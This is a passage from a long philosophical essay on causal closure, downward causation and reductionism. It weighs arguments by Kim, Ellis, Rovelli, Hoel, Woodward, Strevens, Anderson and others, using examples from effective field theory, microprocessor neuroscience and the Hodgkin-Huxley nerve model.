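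On this view, Kim's premise 2 is not true of basic physics, because there are no physical causes at that level to compete with decisions. It is true that smoking causes cancer and that decisions cause movements, but both are higher-level descriptions. This does not affect the argument from closure, which requires only that a microstate and the laws fix what happens next, or how likely each outcome is.

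### Separating determinism from closure

In *Causal Stance*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) develop this into a proposal about language. They argue that Kim equated causal closure with physical determinism, although physics has no words for causes. The equals sign in Newton's law *f* = *ma* can be read in either direction. Someone interested in causes would write *a* := *f*/*m*, meaning that the force sets the acceleration and not the reverse. They call the first kind of description the Physical Stance and the second the Causal Stance, and claim that determinism can be true in the first while causal closure is false in the second.

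Their model has two levels. The upper one selects an equation for the lower one to satisfy, and a feedback mechanism adjusts the lower one until the error is zero. Similarly, if someone turns a thermostat's dial from 18 to 22 degrees, the heater runs until the room reaches 22. Ellis also uses thermostats as examples of goals that control the motion of billions of molecules. In the Causal Stance, the dial controls the air, and the state of the air alone does not determine what the air will do. In the Physical Stance, the dial is another physical object, and the combined state of the dial, heater and air determines what happens.

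Closure appears to fail in the model because the "physical" level of the Causal Stance is only part of the physical system. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi acknowledge that the upper, "mental" level includes additional physical things, which select the equations. These things make a difference from outside the "physical" level, much as a channel affects an ion even if we describe only the ion.

The separation helps against Kim, because it shows that one can accept determinism without denying that decisions are causes. It does not help Ellis, because in a companion paper, *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) require every causal model to translate into a physical one in which physical states alone determine later physical states. Step 1 of the argument from closure is also a claim about what fixes events or their chances, and it does not use the difference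 between cause and effect. The argument therefore does not need the claim that Ohmura and Kuniyoshi reject under the name of closure.

### Hoel's measure of causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to show by calculation that a higher level can contain more causal information than the level below. His measure, *effective information*, is the number of bits of information that a system's starting state gives about its next state if every starting state is equally likely.

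The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, explains the idea with a system of eight microstates. States 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 stays where it is. If all eight are equally likely at the start, the system ends in state 1 seven times out of eight, and the starting microstate gives

⅞ log₂(8/7) + ⅛ log₂ 8 ≈ 0.54 bits.

If we group states 1 to 7 as A and call state 8 B, then A always leads to A, and B to B. If A and B are equally likely, the starting group gives one bit of information about the next group. The coarser description appears to contain nearly twice as much causal information as the finer one.

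Aaronson objects that the two calculations assume different starting probabilities. If all eight microstates are equally likely, group A has a probability of ⅞, not ½. When we use the same probabilities for both levels, the advantage disappears:

| Starting probabilities | Information from the microstate | Information from the group |
|---|---|---|
| ⅛ for each microstate | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
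| ½ for each group | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the top left figure with the bottom right one. When the probabilities match, knowing the microstate is always at least as informative as knowing the group, because anyone who knows the microstate can work out the group.

Hoel answers that an experimenter chooses how to intervene, and that different interventions reveal existing causal structure. This is a fair defence of the measure as a guide to control. Someone who picks between A and B at random controls the outcome better than someone who picks among the eight microstates at random, since most of the second person's choices make no difference. But the calculation does not show that the group affects the system in any way that its microstates do not. Aaronson accepts that people scratch their noses because they itch. He denies only that such causes are a problem for the view that physics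 fixes their behaviour.

### Effective theories and strong emergence

Some physicists think that the relations between theories at different scales already rule out strong emergence, in which higher-level behaviour does not follow from the lower level even in principle. Luu and Meißner (2019), in *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective*, make this case from nuclear physics. One of their examples is Enrico Fermi's theory of radioactive beta decay from the 1930s. Fermi treated the decay as an event at a single point, with a strength *G* that experimenters had to measure. Physicists later found that a heavy particle, the W boson, carries the interaction over a tiny distance. The deeper theory gives Fermi's constant as

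*G* = √2 *g*²/(8*M*²),

where *g* is the strength with which the W interacts and *M* is its mass. With *g* about 0.65 and *M* about 80 gigaelectronvolts, *G* comes to 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ per gigaelectronvolt squared, which agrees with the measured value. Fermi's theory works well at low energies, but its one unexplained number follows from the level below.

Luu and Meißner conclude that whatever an effective theory predicts can in principle be deduced from the lower level. According to Ellis, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has similarly argued that even election results should in principle be deducible. Hossenfelder has also described a possible exception, in which the equations that connect one scale to the next break down somewhere and the constants at larger scales no longer follow from those at smaller ones. Nobody has shown that this happens in ordinary matter.

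Ellis answers that physicists rarely derive effective theories in this way. They usually construct them directly at the higher level or borrow assumptions from it. He quotes Anthony Leggett, a specialist in the physics of materials, who says that nobody has come close to deriving Ohm's law of electrical resistance without assumptions one would hardly make without already knowing the answer. Ellis counts a phenomenon as strongly emergent if its derivation needs concepts from the higher level.

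That standard is too easy to meet. Rovelli needs the concept of a planet to calculate the tide at Marseille, and that concept does not appear in the microphysics, so Jupiter's effect on the drop would be strongly emergent too. Ellis has shown that physicists need higher-level concepts, but Rovelli never denied that.

Luu and Meißner also claim more than their examples support. At the time, nuclear physicists could do such calculations for nuclei of up to about 50 protons and neutrons, so the claim about what holds for brains "in principle" is an extrapolation. Effective field theory mostly relates laws at one scale to laws at another. To deduce an election result, one would also need the microstate of the voters and their surroundings.

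They add that strong emergence is unscientific because it makes no testable predictions, and they compare it to astrology. This criticism is fair for versions in which every particle behaves exactly as microphysics implies, but a version in which particles in brains behave differently would be testable.

### What would require different microphysics

Much of what people call downward causation is compatible with the argument from closure. Membranes can restrict where ions go, programs can direct electrons, and natural selection can determine which proteins exist. Someone who changes a voltage, a thermostat or another person's mind also changes what particles do. In all these cases, the complete microstate already includes the higher-level state, so adding that state separately does not change the chances of what happens next.

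Other forms would need different physics. In the 1920s the philosopher C. D. Broad argued that complex wholes can obey laws of their own, which do not follow from how their parts behave elsewhere. If, for example, an additional force acted on ions only when they were part of a living brain, the Core Theory would be wrong about brains. But as in Page's example, the argument from closure could still hold with amended laws.

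Experiments with ion channels give some evidence against large forces of this kind. Researchers often put the gene for a channel from human nerve cells into a frog's egg, and the egg then makes channels that open and shut as the voltage across its membrane changes. These channels can behave differently from those in neurons, but differences in the membrane and in partner proteins can account for much of this. Such experiments are too imprecise to exclude a very small force.

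A more radical form of downward causation would let a purpose change the chances of what happens next without any change in the complete microstate or the physical laws. This would contradict closure. Aaronson ends his post with a joke theory of this type, in which a cruel force steers history towards disaster, perhaps by making quantum outcomes depart slightly from the Born rule. Though absurd, the theory is a real alternative to the view that microphysics fixes the chances.

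The cosmologist Martin Rees suggested to Ellis that one could trace an embryo's development backwards, atom by atom, without mentioning any higher level. Ellis replied that of course one could, but that the trace could not show whether the higher levels had causal powers. He objects that it would record what happened without explaining why. On his account, then, those powers make no visible difference to which atomic events follow which.

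## Whether what fixes an outcome also explains it

Ellis objects that tracing an embryo's atoms would not explain how it develops. This objection is compatible with every step of the argument from closure. It counts only against explanatory sufficiency, the claim that microphysics leaves nothing unexplained. That claim needs a further premise about what an explanation is.

### Explaining as deriving

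The step from fixing an outcome to explaining it would be valid if explaining an event meant deriving it from laws and initial conditions. The philosopher Carl Hempel developed this idea from the 1940s onwards, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* dates the modern debate from his model. In this *deductive-nomological* model ("nomological" means "involving laws"), an explanation is a valid argument with true premises, including at least one law that the argument needs. Hempel's example was a car radiator that cracks on a cold night. The initial conditions are that the radiator was full of water and tightly closed, and the temperature fell well below freezing. The laws describe how water expands as it freezes and how much pressure iron can withstand.

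If explaining requires only this, and determinism is true, explanatory sufficiency follows almost immediately. The condition is the complete microstate at seven o'clock, the laws are those of microphysics, and the conclusion is the microstate at eight, which *σ* classifies as a decision to take the umbrella. Nobody could write out the derivation, but it would exist, just as a proof can exist before anyone finds it.

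When the laws give only probabilities, the decision itself does not follow from the premises. Hempel therefore added statistical kinds of explanation in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*. He thought that premises could explain a single event only if they made it very likely. If a person had a 95 per cent chance of taking the umbrella, we could then explain their taking it but not their leaving it. Peter Railton proposed a better rule in 1978. To explain why a uranium nucleus decayed, a physicist derives its chance of decaying from quantum mechanics and adds that it did decay. Where chance is irreducible, nobody could give more than Railton's answer to Ellis's demand for an account of why specific events occur.

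The standard counterexample to Hempel's model is a flagpole. If the pole is 10 metres tall and the sun is 40 degrees above the horizon, the shadow is 10/tan 40°, or 11.9 metres, long. The height of the pole explains the length of the shadow. But we can also derive the height from the length, as 11.9 × tan 40° = 10 metres. This argument has true premises and uses the same law, so it meets Hempel's conditions for an explanation, yet the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 metres tall.

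Microphysics allows the same reversal. As long as the quantum state does not collapse, we can use the Schrödinger equation to derive the state at eight o'clock from the state at nine, but what the particles are doing at nine does not explain the decision at eight. *Causal Theories of Explanation* (2014) observes that many of these one-way explanations seem to follow the direction of causation, and Rovelli thinks the basic laws have no such direction.

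A defender could revise the premise to require that the conditions come before the event, but an example from Wesley Salmon shows that the revised premise still fails. A man takes his wife's birth control pills for a year and does not become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so this law and the fact that he took them together entail the result, but the pills made no difference to it. A complete microstate also contains an enormous number of facts that are irrelevant to the outcome.

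### What a derivation can bury

Putnam (1973), in *Reductionism and the nature of psychology*, argued against reducing psychology to physics on the ground that what fixes an outcome may not explain it. A rigid square peg, slightly less than an inch across, goes through a one-inch square hole in a board but not through a one-inch round one. Geometry explains this, because the peg's diagonal is about 1.4 inches, wider than the round hole. Someone with unlimited computing power could also derive the result from the positions of all the particles in the peg and the board. Putnam denied that this derivation would explain the result, because it would hide the relevant features, shape and rigidity, among irrelevant details.

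Lugg, in *Putnam on reductionism*, replies that we could call the derivation an explanation and say only that it is not a *revealing* one. The disagreement would then be about the word "explanation", unless the derivation also leaves out some fact, as it seems to. We can learn from the geometry, but not from the derivation for one peg, that a steel peg would stick just as a wooden one does and that sanding down the corners would let it through.

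Putnam also argued that the laws of a capitalist economy depend on conditions that are accidental from the point of view of physics. Lugg answers that the same is true of Kepler's laws of planetary motion. They follow approximately from Newton's laws only if the central body is much heavier than the others and all the bodies are far apart, which Newton's laws do not guarantee. Yet few people conclude from this that Newton failed to explain the orbits. This is a good reply, and it fits the argument from closure because that argument always starts from a state as well as laws.

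Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981) gives a more precise account of what a derivation can miss. When asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton supposedly answered, "Because that's where the money is." This explains why he robbed banks *rather than other places*, but a priest would have wanted to know why he robbed banks *rather than earning an honest living*. For Garfinkel, every explanation answers a question that contains a contrast of this kind, even if nobody states it.

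In Garfinkel's main example, a fox eats a rabbit. The exact paths of the two animals explain why this fox ate the rabbit at this spot rather than somewhere else, but not why the rabbit was eaten rather than surviving. The size of the fox population explains that better, because if foxes are numerous, the rabbit would probably have met another fox had it taken a different path.

The umbrella decision is similar. The answer to "Why did you take the umbrella rather than leave it?" is the forecast. The answer to "Why did you pick it up with your left hand rather than your right?" might be that you had a coffee cup in your right hand, and the answer to "Why at 8:00:03 rather than 8:00:04?" might involve details of the nervous system. A derivation from the microstate entails that the person took the umbrella with the left hand at 8:00:03, but it doesn't pick out the answer to any of these questions.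 We would still have to work out which of some 10²⁷ particles would have had to be different for each alternative to happen.

### When further detail makes no difference

In *Explanatory autonomy*, Woodward (2018) holds that an explanation shows how the outcome would have changed if certain things had been different. On this view, an explanation can safely leave out microscopic variables that are *conditionally irrelevant* to the outcome, meaning that they do affect it, but changing them makes no further difference once the higher-level variables have fixed values.

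The pressure of a gas is a simple case. For *N* molecules of mass *m* in a volume *V*, the average pressure is

*p* = *Nm*⟨*v*²⟩/3*V*,

where ⟨*v*²⟩ is the average of the squared speeds. The temperature is proportional to the same average. Let four molecules stand in for the whole gas:

| Speeds in metres per second | Average squared speed | Pressure compared with the first gas |
|---|---|---|
| 300, 400, 500, 600 | 215,000 | the same |
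| 200, 300, 300, 800 | 215,000 | the same |
| 300, 400, 500, 700 | 247,500 | 15 per cent higher |

The last row shows that a single molecule's speed matters if nothing compensates for it. The first two rows show that once the temperature, volume and number of molecules are set, it does not matter which molecule has which speed. This is very nearly true of real gases, though Woodward allows for a tiny proportion of exceptional microstates, such as one in which all the molecules are about to rush into the same corner.

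Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, writes the condition in terms of probabilities as

*P*(*A* | *B* and *b*) = *P*(*A* | *B*),

where *A* is the outcome, *B* the higher-level state and *b* the microstate that realises it. This is close to the informational closure that Rosas and colleagues found in their model of memory. It requires more than multiple realisation, which is satisfied if just two microstates make up the same higher-level state. Here *all* the microstates that make up *B* have to give *A* the same chance, or nearly all of them in the approximate version.

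Suppose the person at the door is sure it will rain, hates getting wet and can see the umbrella. Very probably, nearly all the microstates that realise this state of mind lead to the same decision, so someone who cites the forecast and the wish to stay dry leaves out almost nothing that mattered. If the person is wavering, half the microstates might lead to taking the umbrella and half to leaving it, so a purely psychological explanation would omit something the choice depended on. Woodward thinks facts about neurons probably matter to many psychological outcomes even once the psychological facts are given, so an explanation that mixes the two will be better. Robertson similarly treats independence from physics as a matter of degree. Evolutionary biology explains why European robins migrate, but biologists need quantum mechanics to explain how the birds navigate.

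Woodward claims only that the higher-level explanation would be no worse than a microphysical one if somebody could produce both. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, argues that Woodward's standard does not support even this claim. If an explanation is better the more it tells us about how things could have gone differently, microphysical explanations should always be better, since they represent more of the features on which the outcome depends. If the standard instead favours explanations that cover every condition that would produce the outcome, the best ones will be so general that they are almost empty, such as "the target was red, or someone tickled the pigeon" as an explanation of why a pigeon pecked.

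Woodward answers the first objection by pointing out that once the higher-level variables are set, the outcome mostly does not depend on the extra features. He answers the second by treating colour and tickling as separate variables, because an experimenter can change one without the other. He also denies that an explanation counts if it merely "exists in principle". In the mid-1950s Richard Feynman said he did not understand why superconductivity occurred, although he had helped to create the theory that describes the electrons in a superconductor. He lacked the account for which John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later won a Nobel Prize.

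In 1990, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed another role for higher-level facts. When a sealed glass flask cracks because the water inside is boiling, one particular group of molecules breaks the first bond in the glass. But at that temperature, some molecules are almost certain to hit the glass hard enough, and if that group had missed, others would have broken it. In Jackson and Pettit's terms, the temperature *programs for* the crack by ensuring that some suitable microscopic cause is present. This explains why the flask would have cracked even without that particular group, and it doesn't imply that temperature pushes on the glass in addition to the molecules.

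### One law, many materials

In *Special Sciences* (1974), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that physics cannot express many explanatory generalisations. His example was Gresham's law in economics, that bad money drives out good. Money can consist of shells, coins, paper or entries in a ledger. A physical description of an exchange of money would therefore be a huge list of unrelated arrangements joined by "or", and Fodor denied that such a list could appear in a law of physics.

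Elliott Sober asked why the word "or" should prevent a reduction. Ernest Nagel, the philosopher who gave the classic account of reduction as deduction, would have sided with Fodor. *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (Butterfield 2013) reports that Nagel required the microphysical counterpart of a higher-level term to play some role in the microphysics, which rules out a list of very different items joined by "or". Whether or not we call the result a reduction, Fodor's point is about general laws. Each particular exchange of money still has an ordinary physical description.

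Robert Batterman finds a similar problem inside physics. When a fluid approaches its critical temperature *T*c, above which liquid and gas are no longer distinct, the difference in density between the two shrinks in proportion to

(*T*c − *T*)^*β*,

with *β* about 0.33. The value is the same for water, carbon dioxide and xenon, and some magnets lose their magnetism with the same exponent. A derivation from the atoms of xenon would show why xenon behaves like this. A second derivation would do the same for water. Batterman argues that a pile of such derivations would still not explain why such different materials behave alike. To explain that, physicists use the renormalisation group, a method of repeatedly averaging over small-scale detail, which shows that most of the differences between the materials fade away at larger scales.

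Butterfield agrees that this is the right explanation but denies that it counts against reduction. Physicists using the renormalisation group start from microscopic descriptions and deduce that the differences between them stop mattering. His main example is quantum field theory, where terms that could be important at very high energies shrink at low ones, as they do in the series Carroll relies on. Butterfield calls the result a family of reductions. The explanation does start from microphysics, but physicists obtain it by comparing many possible systems, so following the particles of one system would not be enough to provide it.

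### Explaining from below

Reductionists have several ways to accept everyday explanations without giving up the priority of physics. One is Railton's *ideal explanatory text*, an account of all the causes and laws behind an event, down to the smallest detail. Nobody ever writes out the whole text. People explain an event by conveying part of it, and how much they need to convey depends on who is asking. "It was going to rain" is a good explanation of why someone took an umbrella because it conveys a useful part of the text. On this view, Putnam's peg example shows only that reciting the entire text is a poor way to answer a question.

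Michael Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), gives a procedure for removing detail. He starts with a microphysical account of the causes that guaranteed the event, then deletes each detail, or makes it vaguer, for as long as the account still guarantees the event. If a rock weighing 7.31 kilograms breaks a window, he drops the rock's colour and replaces "7.31 kilograms" with something like "more than 5 kilograms". The details that remain are the ones that made a difference. Strevens also requires the remaining account to describe one kind of causal process, which rules out replacing "a heavy rock hit it" with "a heavy rock hit it or a singer held a high note". This requirement avoids the almost empty explanations that worry Franklin-Hall.

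If Strevens is right, the higher-level explanation is the microphysical one without the details that make no difference to the outcome. In the umbrella example, leaving those out would remove nearly every fact about individual ions and keep a pattern of brain activity that a psychologist would call expecting rain.

Applying *T* to the actual microstate *s* gives the outcome for *s* alone, so it doesn't show which details of *s* were idle. To find that out, one has to apply *T* to many other microstates and use *σ* to check which of them also end with the umbrella. These facts all follow from the laws and *σ*. Woodward accepts, following his critic Brad Weslake, that fundamental physics leaves out no information about what would have happened in other circumstances. Explanatory sufficiency is therefore false if a "microphysical account" means the derivation of one outcome from one microstate.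 It is much easier to defend if the account may include what the laws imply for all the alternatives and a classification of them taken from psychology.

In *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992), Steven Weinberg makes a case about laws, starting with the question of why chalk is white. Chalk is white because it absorbs no colour of visible light strongly, which is due to the energies its electrons can have. Those energies follow from quantum mechanics and the properties of electrons and nuclei. Weinberg argued that repeated "why" questions lead down towards the same few principles wherever one starts, and that explanation does not run in the other direction. The properties of chalk, for example, do not explain the charge of the electron. He regarded this as a fact about how nature is arranged and did not think it implied anything about how chemists or biologists should do their work.

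Weinberg is right about chalk, and the flagpole example supports him because it shows that explanations have a direction. But he accepted that explanations in sciences such as biology also involve historical accidents. The physics of water and fabric explains why umbrellas keep people dry, but to explain why this person took one at eight, we have to go back in time to a forecast, and only then down to the physics of clouds and synapses.

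Jaegwon Kim argued in the late 1980s that an event cannot have two explanations that are each complete and independent of the other. Norman Malcolm had earlier described a man who climbs a ladder to fetch his hat from the roof. One explanation is that he wanted the hat, and another mentions only nerves and muscles. On Kim's principle, if the second explanation is complete, the first must be incomplete or depend on it. Kim's exclusion argument makes a similar claim about causes.

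The principle is plausible, but it undermines ordinary explanations less than it seems to. Rovelli can say the two explanations are not independent, because wanting the hat is itself a configuration of particles. Garfinkel can say they answer different questions. The nerves explain why the man's leg moved exactly as it did, while wanting the hat explains why he climbed up rather than staying on the ground.

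### Reducing and rebuilding

Philip Anderson, a theorist of solids, agreed with Weinberg that explanations lead down to simple laws, but denied that we can therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. In *More Is Different* (1972), he wrote that "the reductionist hypothesis does not by any means imply a constructionist one".

One of his examples was the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen tunnels back and forth through the base tens of billions of times a second, so the molecule has no lasting "up" or "down", as the symmetry of the quantum laws would suggest. A sugar molecule is too large to turn into its mirror image in any reasonable time, and living things make sugars of one handedness. A chemist who already knows that sugars are handed can use quantum mechanics to explain why they stay that way,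 but someone who had only the symmetrical equations would have little reason to expect handedness.

Both sides of the debate over reduction have claimed Anderson's support. Luu and Meißner accuse Ellis of presenting him as an opponent of reduction, although Anderson says in the same paper that he fully accepts it. They are right, since Anderson never denies that higher-level behaviour follows from the laws in principle. He was partly arguing about money and prestige. According to Robertson, the physics of solids lagged far behind particle physics in funding, and Anderson wanted to show that it was just as fundamental.

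The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *Why free will is beyond physics* (Physics World, 2021). He accepts that phenomena are reducible but denies that their causes are. If causes were reducible, he argues, we would have to say that conditions in the Big Bang caused chimpanzees, but nothing there deserves to be called their cause. He thinks the proper explanation is the history of environments and mutations that shaped them. Nobody could tell from the early universe what would matter for chimpanzees. But those environments and mutations were physical events too, so Strevens could accept Ball's explanation and regard it as microphysics with the irrelevant parts left out.

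### A fully known microprocessor

Brains are a poor place to test these ideas because nobody has a complete microphysical account of one. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested a related idea on a chip for which they had something comparable. The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed it under a microscope and mapped the connections of its 3,510 main transistors. A simulation gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours" and applied standard neuroscience methods to about 10 seconds of each.

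One experiment imitated brain damage by forcing each transistor in turn to stay on, and tested whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published figures add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Some of the 186 transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that only one game happened to need. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might mistake some of these for "Donkey Kong transistors".

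Other methods misled in similar ways. The activity of a few transistors tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of them had a direct role in setting it. Average activity in different areas of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between areas correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds results. For Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. The most successful method compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. Even this method revealed little about how the chip processes information.

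An engineer explains the chip by saying that it fetches an instruction, decodes it, adds two numbers and stores the result. The simulation contains no such description, but we can derive every frame of every game from it. By Hempel's standard, the simulation explains why the first frame of Donkey Kong appears. If so, someone can have a complete explanation of what a system does and still have almost no idea how it works.

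The experiment does not show that the transistors leave anything about the chip unexplained, since adders and registers consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording's conclusion is about methods, and they think better ones might succeed, especially if researchers could make the chip repeat a single operation or already suspected that it contained adders. They also warn against generalising too quickly from chips to brains, which are noisier, work in parallel and evolved. They used the methods in a deliberately simple way, on a chip that was only starting up its games.

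### The nerve impulse

Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests that Hodgkin and Huxley gave us a fairly satisfying account of the single neuron, while nobody knows what the brain's equivalents of adders and registers are. Their full equation for the membrane of a squid's nerve fibre, published in 1952, is

*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *g*(Na) *m*³*h* (*V* − *E*(Na)) − *g*(K) *n*⁴ (*V* − *E*(K)) − *g*(L) (*V* − *E*(L)),

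where *I* is the current that reaches the patch of membrane. The other terms on the right are the currents that sodium, potassium and a small leak carry through it. The quantities *m*, *h* and *n* vary between 0 and 1 and describe how far the routes for sodium and potassium are open.

Hodgkin and Huxley obtained most of the constants from experiments. These include the membrane's capacity *C*, the maximum conductances *g* (120 units for sodium, 36 for potassium and 0.3 for the leak) and the formulas for how quickly *m*, *h* and *n* respond to the voltage. They chose the fourth power of *n* because it fitted the potassium current's slow start, and remarked that a fifth or sixth power might fit better. Physical chemistry gives a formula for the voltages *E* at which sodium and potassium stop flowing, but the formula requires measured concentrations. If sodium is nine times as concentrated outside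 the fibre as inside, the formula gives about 55 millivolts.

Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their equations to measurements made with the voltage held steady, which prevents an impulse. Huxley then used a hand-cranked calculator to work out what would happen when the voltage was free to change. The calculated impulse had the right shape and travelled at 18.8 metres per second, compared with 21.2 in a real fibre.

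Biologists now know much more about where the numbers come from. A potassium channel has four similar parts, each with its own voltage sensor, which makes sense of the fourth power. In 2012 researchers at D. E. Shaw Research simulated, atom by atom, how a potassium channel shuts when the voltage changes. If somebody could derive all the constants this way from the atoms of the membrane, the derivation would explain why the sodium conductance is 120 rather than 60, and it would predict how a mutation or a drug would affect the channel. These gains are what Weinberg's arrows would lead us to expect.

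Deriving the constants from quantum mechanics instead of measuring them with an electrode would not change the calculation of the impulse's speed, because a value of 120 has the same effect in the equation either way. Given the constants, the atomic details are conditionally irrelevant to the speed. The philosopher Carl Craver argues that Hodgkin and Huxley described how the membrane's conductance changes but did not explain why, because they did not know the mechanism. Hodgkin and Huxley said much the same, warning that the success of their equations was no evidence for the mechanism they had in mind. But they did explain the impulse by showing how it depends on those changes in conductance.

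### Explanation and understanding

Some of these objections concern what an outcome depends on, which is a fact about the world, and others concern whether people can understand it, which also depends on their memory, training and patience. Not everyone separates these two questions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* describes a view in cognitive science on which an explanation is a kind of mental representation. On that view, a derivation too long for any mind to hold would not explain anything, and explanatory sufficiency would fail for that reason alone.

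Objections about what people can understand or calculate do little to threaten reductionism. Putnam's complaint that the relevant facts get buried is mainly of this kind, and so is Anderson's point about rebuilding. Laughlin and Pines's doubts about calculating from the exact equations also belong here, as do Feynman's puzzlement and the microprocessor experiment, which show that someone can have the basic laws, or even a complete simulation, without understanding what they describe. Woodward would object to including Feynman, because he thinks that whether anyone has actually produced an explanation is an objective matter.

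In some cases, what explains an outcome does not depend on the limits of human intelligence. A being with unlimited intelligence could derive a flagpole's height from its shadow, but would be wrong to think that the shadow explained the height. It would also be wrong to think that birth control pills explain why a man who takes them does not get pregnant. It could still see that the speeds of individual molecules make no difference to the pressure once the temperature is set, and that xenon and water behave alike as they approach their critical points. Explanations that involve a contrast depend partly on us, because people choose which question to ask. But once someone has asked why the rabbit got eaten rather than surviving, the number of foxes is the right answer whether or not anybody knows it.

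In emails that Ellis published, Rovelli compares two descriptions of a trip from Verona to Marseille. One gives the velocity at every instant, and the other gives an average velocity and some stops for snacks. He correctly points out that the second contains less information. But a friend who asks why the trip took so long wants to hear about the snacks. The velocities show every stop, but they don't show that the traveller was hungry. To find that out from the particles, one would have to include the traveller's stomach and brain and know which of their microstates count as hunger.

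## Reasons and choices if physics fixes the outcome

Ellis demands that physics account for the particular words in Rovelli's emails. The state of Rovelli's brain as he began a sentence may have made those words very likely. Ellis's deeper worry is that if particles fixed the words, Rovelli's reasons can seem to have had no effect on them. The emails contained arguments, and readers take an argument seriously because they assume its author had reasons for it. Ellis adds that science is impossible unless people can choose between theories "on the basis of coherence and evidence". He argues that a theory that rules out such choices undermines the research that supposedly led to it.

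### The self-defeat argument

Epicurus, whom Chevarie-Cossette (2019), in *Is Free Will Scepticism Self-Defeating?*, credits with the first argument of this kind, said that people who believe everything happens by necessity cannot criticise anyone who disagrees, because on their own view the disagreement is necessary too. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote that if his opinions resulted from chemical processes in his brain, they were "determined by the laws of chemistry, not of logic". Haldane withdrew the argument in 1954, but the philosopher Karl Popper later revived it in *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism*. Against the argument from closure, it runs:

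1. If physics fixes what a person believes, reasons do not.
2. A belief that reasons do not fix is unjustified.
3. If the argument from closure is sound, physics fixes every belief, including the belief that the argument is sound.

*Therefore, if the argument from closure is sound, nobody is justified in believing it.*

(The same worry arises if physics fixes only how likely each belief is.)

Even if this argument succeeds, it does not show that physics leaves any outcome open. Chevarie-Cossette imagines a student, Tommy, who believes that he will not form any justified beliefs today. Tommy may be right, but if he is, that belief is unjustified too. In the same way, closure could be true even if nobody could justifiably believe it.

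Premise 2 is plausible. If someone came to believe in closure only because of a blow to the head, reasons played no part and the belief is unjustified. Premise 1 is much weaker, as a pocket calculator illustrates. When someone types 7 + 8, the calculator's microstate and the laws of physics fix which parts of the display light up. The display also follows the rules of addition, since it would have shown 16 if the person had typed 9 instead of 8. In the notation of the argument from closure, *σ* classifies a vast number of microstates as "adding 7 and 8", and *T* takes nearly all of them to microstates that *σ* classifies as "showing 15". The levels mesh, and the rule for the higher level is addition. Likewise, a chess program may move its queen because a bishop is attacking it, although the program's electrons obey the same laws as any others.

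Physics World's *going loopy over consciousness* describes Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer made of toppling dominoes that factorises whole numbers. When the computer is given 641, one particular domino is still standing at the end. One explanation is that no other domino hit it, while Hofstadter's is that 641 is prime. If the input had been 642, which is even, that domino would have fallen. Both explanations are correct, and both are compatible with dominoes falling only when something pushes them.

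Robert Nozick pointed out in 1974 that the causes of a belief might have nothing to do with reasons for it, but they might also "go through" reasons and have their effect only because the reasons are good (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Never Mind*, 2010). Rovelli's understanding of his chess example was a brain state that helped cause what he typed. If he had noticed a flaw in the example, his brain would have been in a different state and he would probably have typed something else.

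This answer requires reasons to have effects. Chevarie-Cossette argues that someone who believes something *for* a reason must believe it partly because of that reason, so it isn't enough that a belief can be both caused and justified. Rovelli can meet this condition, since he treats states of mind as configurations of particles. But anyone who concludes from Kim's exclusion argument that mental states cause nothing must also conclude that nobody believes anything for a reason. Chevarie-Cossette accepts that the charge of self-defeat succeeds against this view.

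### How matter comes to follow reasons

A faulty calculator that displays 14 for 7 + 8 obeys the laws of physics just as strictly as a working one. The two differ in how their parts are arranged. Engineers arrange the parts of calculators, while natural selection and learning arrange those of brains.

A very simple hypothetical neuron should signal "take the umbrella" only if rain is forecast *and* the person is going out. It has one input for each condition, and both connections start with a strength of 1. The neuron fires if its active inputs add up to at least 1, so at first it fires if either condition holds. Each time it fires wrongly, the active connection weakens by 0.3. After one mistake of each kind, both connections have a strength of 0.7.

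| Rain forecast? | Going out? | Total before learning | Total after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2.0 (fires) | 1.4 (fires) |
| Yes | No | 1.0 (fires) | 0.7 (silent) |
| No | Yes | 1.0 (fires) | 0.7 (silent) |
| No | No | 0 (silent) | 0 (silent) |

The neuron now follows the logical rule for "and". This required only physical changes, but they happened because some of its answers were wrong. Learning in real brains is far more complicated, but physical changes can depend on mistakes there too.

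Selection does something similar over generations. An animal that sees three lions enter a thicket and two leave is more likely to die young if its brain then treats the thicket as empty. Later generations will therefore tend to inherit brains that get such cases right, and whose physical changes therefore match subtraction, at least for small numbers.

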